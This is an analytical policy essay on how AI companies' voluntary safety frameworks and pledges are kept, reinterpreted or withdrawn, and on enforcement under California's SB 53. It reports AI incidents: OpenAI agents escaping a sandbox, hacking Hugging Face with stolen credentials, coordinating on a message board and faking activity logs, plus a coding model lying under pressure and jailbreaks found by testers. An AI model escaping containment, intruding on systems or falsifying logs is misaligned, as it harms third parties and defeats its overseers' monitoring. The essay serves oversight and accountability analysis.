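A critic in the comments on the post disputed that the old policy had been conditional all along. The critic argued that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when others made equivalent commitments, it "could have said that directly", and called the change massive. Other commenters doubted that the policy had ever made clear when Anthropic would pause, and the critic replied that the conditions for pausing were "very clear, right in the text".

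Both sides are partly right. The conditions for a pause were fairly clear, and so was Anthropic's power to change them. But a reader could reasonably have taken the conditions as a commitment and overlooked Anthropic's power to change them.

Kaplan's argument is harder to judge, because it depends on how a pause would affect everyone else. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful company's models carry a 1% risk of catastrophe in a given year and its competitors' models carry a further 3%. If the careful company pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls from about 4% to 3%. The pause makes the world more dangerous only if it raises the competitors' risk by more than one percentage point. That could happen if the pause ended safety research that benefits the whole industry, or gave less careful companies more influence over future rules. But a pause by a leading company might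 also lower the competitors' risk, by persuading a government to act or by relieving some of the pressure on them to hurry. Nobody has good estimates of the real numbers.

Researchers at GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance, became more positive about the new version as they examined it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they welcomed the Roadmap and Risk Reports for making the company's work more visible, though both rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. On balance, they preferred honesty about a company's limits to "commitments that won't be followed in practice". They also worried that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

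Chris Painter, METR's policy director, also told Time that without clear thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

Under the old text of Anthropic's policy, an employee could object that a model had crossed a threshold, that the safeguards were missing and that Anthropic therefore had to stop. Under the new text, the employee would also have to show that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors, which its leaders judge. Risk Reports make problems easier to see, but it is now harder to argue that a particular decision breaks the policy.

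Later revisions restored some outside scrutiny. Anthropic announced on April 29, 2026 that version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of a Risk Report. The trust can also approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic chooses, which is useful because a company that picks its own reviewers may pick lenient ones. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly. These powers do not let the trust stop a release. However, the trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, so trustees alarmed by a review could eventually change who makes that decision, though probably too slowly to affect a model due out the following week.

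### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Companies have also made joint safety pledges to governments. A company cannot rewrite a joint pledge by itself, which removes one weakness of the frameworks, but it can still interpret the pledge as it likes if nobody is responsible for deciding what it means.

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, to protect unreleased models from theft, and to publish what their models could and could not do. They also agreed to help outsiders report weaknesses and to develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Several of the promises applied only to models more powerful than any then available.

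The signatories meant these commitments to last until regulations covered much the same issues. They named no one to receive complaints and set no penalty for a breach. An outside tester who found a dangerous flaw could tell the company, and perhaps the press, but could not ask anyone to rule that the company had broken its commitments.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were more specific. Each company agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, to explain how it would stay below them, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't. Companies also promised to assign responsibility for safety internally and to publish how they were carrying out the commitments, except for information that was dangerous or commercially sensitive.

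The companies agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and the public were involved in checking whether the companies followed their frameworks. A company could therefore keep this promise by saying that outsiders had no role.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy shows why the lack of a judge matters. By signing the Seoul commitments, Anthropic promised not to develop a model whose risks it can't control. A critic might say that this promise conflicts with version 3.0, which makes a pause depend on Anthropic's position relative to its competitors. Anthropic could answer that each signatory sets its own thresholds and may revise them. Both arguments are reasonable, but nobody has standing under the Seoul commitments to have the dispute decided.

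### The White House accord of September 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed a new pledge at the White House on September 29, 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, use its other title, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and explain that "super intelligence" here means AI in general, because President Trump prefers that term.

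The accord is two pages long and asks for four layers of control. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
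- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors. It must ensure that the company fixes what they find.

This is a better design than either of the earlier pledges. An auditor can find a breach that no employee has dared to report, and the committee has a duty to act on it. If its members are truly independent, the committee could also force a decision that management opposes.

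It is hard to make objectors independent at some of these companies. Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, is its chief executive and controls most of the shareholder votes, so directors who stopped a release he wanted could lose their seats. Auditors face a milder version of the same problem if the company they audit chooses and pays them.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. A company that never appointed an auditor would therefore face no set consequence under the accord. Trump described it as "morally binding", and Zuckerberg called it a start. Its text says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

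He also told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). This idea has some merit. Competitors understand the technology and would gain if a rival had to delay a product, a motive that chemical companies in the Responsible Care programme mostly lacked. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could help them recognise poor practice.

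But a company can't see a rival's internal tests, and accusing a rival may invite scrutiny of its own conduct. The signatories also share an interest in avoiding regulation that would bind them all. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said after the meeting that developers were "moving together as one". Such unity may help them agree on standards, but it makes them less likely to accuse one another publicly.

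*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that outside experts disagreed about the accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after the companies' recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks. The article also notes that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before.

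An overseer with the power to hear complaints would answer part of this criticism. On September 29, Trump said he would name someone within days to oversee the accord, and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". In early October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, which Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) describes as a four-member team, led by Jay Clayton, that will coordinate the government's work on AI.

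Coordinating federal AI policy is a different job from deciding whether Google or xAI has kept its word. Clayton has experience enforcing rules against large companies, as a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. But unless the team also takes on the job of judging whether companies keep their commitments, an auditor has nobody to appeal to under the accord if a board committee ignores its warnings.

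## What happened when AI safety commitments were missed, reinterpreted or withdrawn

No official body decides whether an AI company has kept its voluntary safety commitments, so researchers and campaigners try to work it out from what the companies publish. Some have scored many companies at once, while others have examined a single release and accused the company of breaking its commitments.

### Scoring what companies disclose

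Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments. Seven had signed in July 2023, eight joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 gave enough evidence that it was doing what it had promised. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

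The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did particularly badly on their commitment to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on it.

These scores measure what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. Only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public, so a company could keep the other seven without telling anyone. Suppose one company has an excellent team for catching insiders who steal model weights but doesn't disclose it, while another describes such a team on its website and then cuts it to one person. Only the second company gets a point. The gap may be especially wide in security, since publishing details of a defence can help a thief.

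Some of the errors favour the companies. Fourteen companies got full marks for helping people recognise AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other behaviour contradicted it, because the commitments were too vague to support a stricter test. The 53% is therefore the share of promises for which companies had published adequate evidence, and the share they kept could be higher or lower. The study also can't show whether the companies would have done the same things without signing anything.

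In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published a broader assessment, the *AI Safety Index*. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They used public evidence up to June 3, including news reports and safety tests of the models, and a survey that five companies answered. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

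The index relies less on companies' own documents than the White House study did, but the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. The panel also grades companies' practices against its own standards rather than against their promises, so a company that promised nothing and did nothing would fail.

The panel's standards are open to dispute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that let anyone download their models. It argued that its customers can add the safety controls they need, and that models open to independent scrutiny are a check on the few companies that would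 otherwise decide what is safe for everyone.

The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. This finding depends much less on the panel's standards than its others do, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of each company's framework. The best-known case is Anthropic's rewriting of its policy in February 2026. Accusations that a company has broken a commitment still in force are harder to settle than claims that it has openly withdrawn one.

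### OpenAI and the "ambiguous" clause

A table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists each level of dangerous capability with its risk and the safeguards required. If a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity, the table requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means that a model works against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research.

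The safeguards column sets no further condition, but the risk column describes a danger from High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on its new coding model, the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that it had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment. In a note, it said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. OpenAI said it had meant that a model needed the misalignment safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy.

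The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that the model had completed its full testing process and had not shown long-range autonomy, a conclusion its internal Safety Advisory Group supported. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, was unconvinced and wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him.

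The Midas Project's reading seems more natural, because people look in the safeguards column to see which safeguards they need, and that column doesn't mention autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post from around the framework's release, had already read the clause this way, though with a "probably". OpenAI's reading has some support too. The framework's entry on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model also has High capabilities, which suggests that the company had the combination in mind.

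The larger problem is that OpenAI treated uncertainty inconsistently. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. It also had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks, but it treated the lack of evidence about autonomy as a reason not to apply the safeguards. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, the model would have needed the safeguards on either reading of the clause.

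Nobody has publicly ruled on the dispute. In March 2026, OpenAI repeated its interpretation in the safety report for its next High model, *GPT-5.4 Thinking*. In July, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Nolan (2026) reported that the Midas Project was again asking about the same safeguards, because the models had apparently worked on their own for days.

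An objection needs four conditions to work, and standing was the first to fail. Outsiders could see the problem because OpenAI had described it in its report, and the Midas Project was willing to object. But the framework gives outsiders no right to a decision on their objections. An employee could have complained internally, but the group that advises management on such questions had already sided with the company. California's attorney general may have standing under state law, but the office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

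### Google's Deep Think update

On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google promised in its Frontier Safety Framework to run new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

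In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher accuses Google of letting people use a new model for seven days while pointing to an evaluation of its predecessor. When the watchdog asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. After a further question, the spokesperson added that extra safety tests by Google had confirmed the launch was safe. The following week, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

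That inference is plausible, but it doesn't show a breach. The promise that Gallagher quotes was to evaluate the model, which Google says it did, and it doesn't cover publishing the results. ARC-AGI-2 also doesn't measure dangerous abilities, although a jump of 53 percentage points is surely a good reason to check for them. The comparison is between Deep Think and the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro, so some of the jump may come from the special mode rather than the update.

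The dispute depends on which model Deep Think was running on and what Google had tested before February 12. Only Google knew these facts, so the first condition failed: nobody outside the company could see whether there had been a breach. Standing would have been the next obstacle, but even a judge with full authority would have had to start by asking Google for its records.

Timing made this worse, because the best evidence against Google's first answer was the release of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a week after Deep Think launched. A ruling at that point could not have undone the public's use of Deep Think during that week.

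### xAI's limit on dishonesty

Most safety thresholds require some judgement, but xAI set one that anybody could check. In its August 2025 framework, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test.

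xAI replied that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit did not apply. There is some logic to this, because a test of dishonesty in conversation may say little about how a model writes software. But Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts on its own, as coding models increasingly do, than when it only talks. A coding model that falsely reports that its program passed every test could do real damage. If xAI thought coding models needed a different limit, it could have put one in the framework it had published the week before.

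This is the clearest of the three cases because the limit and the score were both numbers, so outsiders could see the conflict. The Midas Project objected, but nobody had standing to get a ruling, and California's law requiring companies to follow their frameworks did not take effect until January 2026. The second factor in the formula for the chance that a breach has a consequence was therefore zero.

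xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49% on the same test, just under the limit. The limit may have pushed the company to make its models more honest, which would be a real effect without any enforcement. Or xAI may have adjusted the model until it passed that particular test. Either way, a model that lies in 49% of the test's cases is hardly reliable, so complying with this limit would not have guaranteed much safety.

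### Commitments that companies kept

Companies have also kept commitments when no outsider could force them to. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model needed them. Its tests could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological or similar weapon, so Anthropic added filters against such uses and tightened its protection of the model weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

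This is good evidence that a voluntary commitment can change what a company does. The safeguards cost money and can block some harmless requests, and Anthropic could have interpreted its uncertain test results as not requiring them. But it could still release the model. Keeping a promise to pause would cost much more, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to do so nine months later.

OpenAI faced a more demanding test in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. No OpenAI model had reached that level before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its testing, paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, and said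 it would slow development until it had the right safeguards. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

OpenAI delayed a valuable product and told the public why, which counts in its favour. It is less clear whether the company did everything it had promised. OpenAI's framework says that when a model reaches the Critical level, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI slowed down and paused some activities, which is less than a halt. It might answer that it had already specified the safeguards, so the framework no longer required a halt. An outsider can't easily tell whether a halt was still required, so even an apparently kept promise depends on the company's own reading of it.

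The company also decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, outside testers spent 3,526 hours attacking its protections against misuse by hackers. According to OpenAI, they found six "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably get around a model's safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged the remaining risk low enough to release the model, partly because it could detect and ban people who used such methods. That decision may have been reasonable, but OpenAI needed no outside approval to make it.

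At the end of September 2026, OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont calls the decision a delay, but *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (Otago Daily Times, 2026) treats it as a cancellation.

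OpenAI did not say that a particular clause of its framework required it to hold the model back, so the decision may have owed more to good judgement than to keeping a promise. The company was also under outside pressure. No outsider could order it to delay the release, but several could make trouble for it after a bad one. OpenAI had recently disclosed that its AI agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and its president was due at the White House the day after the announcement. Two days after the announcement, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over risks to consumers. That investigation had reportedly been under way for months, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

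### Staff, reputation and customers

The GPT-6.1 decision suggests that employees can sometimes fill the role of a formal objector. They know about problems long before the public does, and a company that ignores its best researchers may lose them. But the researchers had to persuade OpenAI to wait because they could not force it to, so staff pressure works best at companies that already listen to their employees.

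Companies differ a lot in how they treat employees who speak out. The Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Its reviewers thought that several companies, including OpenAI, had not followed their policies in practice. They criticised Meta most sharply, for enforcing an agreement that barred criticism of the company.

Reputation can influence a company even if its staff say nothing. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and took the growing number of responses as a sign that companies cared about their grades. He has an interest in believing this, since the survey is his institute's. Grades also have less influence on companies that care less about them. xAI, which had answered earlier surveys, did not answer this one, and it fell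 from fourth place to seventh.

Reputation is also a weaker deterrent than a formal objection. The earlier condition for a breach to be a bad bet, pL > (1 − p)G, assumes that a successful objection undoes the breach, so the company keeps its gain G only if it escapes. If critics can only damage the company's reputation, the product stays on the market and the company keeps G whether or not they catch it. With p as the chance of getting caught and L as the resulting loss, the breach is then a bad bet only if

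pL > G

When p is 0.9, a formal objection deters the breach if the loss is more than about 11% of the gain, while reputation alone deters it only if the loss is more than about 111% of the gain. Even if exposure were certain, the loss from embarrassment would have to be greater than the gain from the launch.

Fear of embarrassment can also discourage companies from making clear promises. Critics could show that xAI had exceeded its limit on dishonesty because it had published an exact number. If it had promised only to keep dishonesty "acceptably low", nobody could have shown that 71.9% was too high. A company can protect its reputation by making vague promises, which is easier than behaving well. This may be one reason why companies' frameworks rarely contain numerical thresholds, as the Future of Life Institute found, although many of the risks are also hard to quantify.

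Customers are a good substitute for an objector when a breach would hurt them. A business does not want an AI agent that takes unauthorised actions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1. Customers have much less reason to ask how a company monitors models that only its own staff use, which was the issue with GPT-5.3-Codex. The White House study fits this pattern. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but most published nothing showing how they protected their model weights.

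Investors may push the other way. Gallagher cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard their safety policies once these became inconvenient. Hermle and Leicht reasoned that training a leading model costs so much that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for it will not tolerate commitments that reduce their returns. The ASL-3 safeguards and the Astra delays are evidence against the strongest version of this argument, but the weakened pledges to pause support a milder one, in which companies keep their commitments until they become very expensive.

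### Breaches that nobody sees

Each of the three disputes began with something the company had made public. OpenAI described the gap in its monitoring, xAI published both its limit and its model's score, and Google released a model that made its earlier answer look doubtful. If OpenAI and xAI had disclosed less, they might not have been accused. A list of known breaches therefore partly reflects which companies are more open, and it will omit any company that publishes nothing about its tests.

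Lists of kept commitments have the opposite bias, because companies have good reason to announce that they delayed a launch for safety and not to disclose that they skipped a test. Comparing the number of known cases of each kind would therefore be a poor way to estimate how often companies keep their word.

Some breaches might not be visible even to a company's own employees. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. But suppose the pressure did lead a company to place a model just below a threshold when it belonged just above. The framework requires no safeguards for a model below the threshold, so an employee who checked every requirement would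 find that the company had met them all.

Companies also use new models internally before releasing them, and outsiders may not know these models exist. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external testing related to internal use, and it indicated that external testers finished only after its staff had used the model broadly for a period. A breach during that period could go unnoticed outside the company, even if many watchdogs were reading its reports.

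It is hard to say how common broken commitments are. One watchdog, using mostly public documents, found three plausible cases in about six months. The real number could be far higher, but it could also be lower, because nobody with the authority to decide has ruled that any of the three was a breach.

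## Laws that make companies follow their own frameworks, and who enforces them

When the disputes over OpenAI's monitoring clause and Google's Deep Think update began in February 2026, only California's attorney general might have had the authority to settle them. The state's Senate Bill 53, which had taken effect on January 1, was the first framework law in the United States, meaning a law that requires AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. Under the law, the attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework.

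### What SB 53 requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's danger thresholds, its use of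 outside testers and the risks of using models internally.

The companies decide what to promise on each subject, and no official has to approve those promises. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a low minimum standard, because a company can adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

A company can also change the plan, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This is weaker than Anthropic's 2025 promise to publish changes before they took effect. A company could apparently loosen a requirement, release a model the next day and tell the public three weeks later. The attorney general might argue that the published version binds the company until a new one replaces it, but the law doesn't settle the question.

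Other provisions make breaches easier to see. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, though the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

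The public can see only some of this information. Companies can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, although they must generally explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years. The state's public records law does not cover the summaries on internal use or the safety incident reports. Anyone can report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office has to review only developers' reports, and members of the public have no right to an answer.

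A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue to recover the penalty, though employees who report violations have some protection and could bring the attorney general evidence.

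### How large the penalty is

Legislators first proposed a limit of $10 million. An analysis for a California Assembly committee lists the reduction to $1 million among the amendments that softened the bill.

The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold (about $1.37 million). Most of the best-known developers are much larger. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of more than $400 billion for 2025, or about $1.1 billion a day, so it takes in $1 million in less than 80 seconds.

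Paying a penalty doesn't undo a release, so the expected loss has to exceed the whole gain to deter a breach, as with damage to a company's reputation. Suppose that skipping a required test lets a company release a model a week early and earn an extra $5 million. Even if the company were certain to pay the maximum penalty for each violation, the attorney general would have to prove more than five violations to make the breach unprofitable. If the company had an even chance of escaping the penalty, the attorney general would have to prove more than ten.

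The law has no rule for counting violations. A court might count one for each model, each broken promise or each day, so the total could vary enormously. A lawsuit would also bring legal costs and bad publicity, and might force the company to hand over internal documents. These consequences could worry a large company more than the penalty.

### Three releases without risk tiers

The February accusation against OpenAI depended on how to read a table in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had written before SB 53 passed. In May 2026 the company published the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document for the law.

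Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI promised in the new document to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI would assign the model a tier from one to three for each kind of risk, and the tier would determine the safeguards the model needed.

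OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Its safety reports for the three releases didn't mention the tiers or include sections on the four categories. In September the Midas Project accused the company of breaking the law at least three times.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its safety work, and that the newer document described how that work met particular legal requirements. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under the Preparedness Framework.

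This accusation is easier to check than the February one, because a reader only has to look for the tiers in the safety reports. Their absence doesn't prove that OpenAI never assigned them. If OpenAI assigned them privately, it may have kept its promise to assess the models, but it would still have to show that it had met its separate duty under SB 53 to publish a summary of those assessments and their results.

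OpenAI's best defence is probably that the results it published under the Preparedness Framework are the summary the law requires, in different terms, since the law does not mention tiers. This defence could work for cyberattacks, where OpenAI clearly published an assessment. It looks much weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the framework does not assess. Loss of control became a pressing concern after OpenAI's own agents escaped from a test in July.

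If a court found against OpenAI and counted one violation for each release, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. Counting one for each missing tier would make twelve violations and raise the maximum to $12 million.

### One document for the law and another for everything else

Anthropic also has two documents, the Frontier Compliance Framework it published for SB 53 in December 2025 and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it kept as a voluntary policy that could go further than the law required. This implies that Anthropic can commit to less in the legal document.

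A company has good reasons to limit what it promises in its legal document, since every extra promise is another way to incur a penalty. A voluntary policy can include goals the company may not reach, or procedures it wants to test and revise. If the law applied to all of that, a cautious lawyer would probably advise the company to delete the most ambitious parts. Fear of embarrassment already discourages companies from making clear promises, and the risk of a lawsuit discourages them further.

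The policy people read most closely may not be the one the attorney general can enforce. For example, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, it changed its voluntary policy.

The separation may not hold up in court, though. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", whatever the company calls it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy both seem to fit that definition. The attorney general could argue that a company has to comply with every document that fits it, and the company would answer that the law refers to a single framework, the one the company has published and labelled as such.

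The ban on misleading the public about how a developer manages catastrophic risk also applies to statements outside the legal document. A company could therefore break the law if its voluntary policy described a safeguard that the company knew didn't exist. It probably wouldn't break the law by describing its plans honestly and later abandoning them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models were in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service for fetching software. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that they got out by finding a previously unknown flaw in the service and moving through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access.

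The models reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to the test. They used stolen credentials and other methods to break into its systems. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on July 16. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models were responsible.

The San Francisco news site Mission Local gives details from a later investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. About 1,200 AI agents found a message board where agents left notes for each other, and 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

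SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. But at a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The law recognises four kinds of incident:

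- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

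The first three plainly don't fit, since the hack killed or injured no one and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is less clear. The law excludes evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED reported that this exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed that evaluation to measure hacking skill.

Faking activity logs looks a lot like deceiving a developer to avoid monitoring. To meet the definition, it would still have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is debatable. METR and Redwood published their report in late August, more than two weeks after Snow testified, so the public did not have this evidence then. Snow's office can't impose penalties. The attorney general could read the definition differently, and a court would have the final word.

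Legislators had chosen a narrow definition. The committee analysis that records the lower penalty also lists an amendment limiting some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. There is a case for this, because an agency that received a report about every odd laboratory result might miss the serious incidents. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the law to Mission Local, saying it was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

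A rule that applies only after someone is killed or injured can't give much warning. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the hack. That bill would also have required annual outside audits. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

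OpenAI, which had opposed the vetoed bill, also wanted a stricter law by then. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that the company asked for amendments to SB 53 that would "expand safeguards".

A mandatory report would have changed little in the Hugging Face case, because the victim noticed the attack and announced it. Mandatory reports matter more when a victim doesn't know who is responsible. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the previously undisclosed hijacking of a German website in May. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not require a report of that incident either.

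### The attorney general's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September. At the end of the month he served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, and a watchdog like the Midas Project cannot issue one. METR and Redwood had seen what OpenAI agreed to show them. Their investigation covered only 18 days, and they had accepted OpenAI's condition that they would not examine how well its safeguards had worked.

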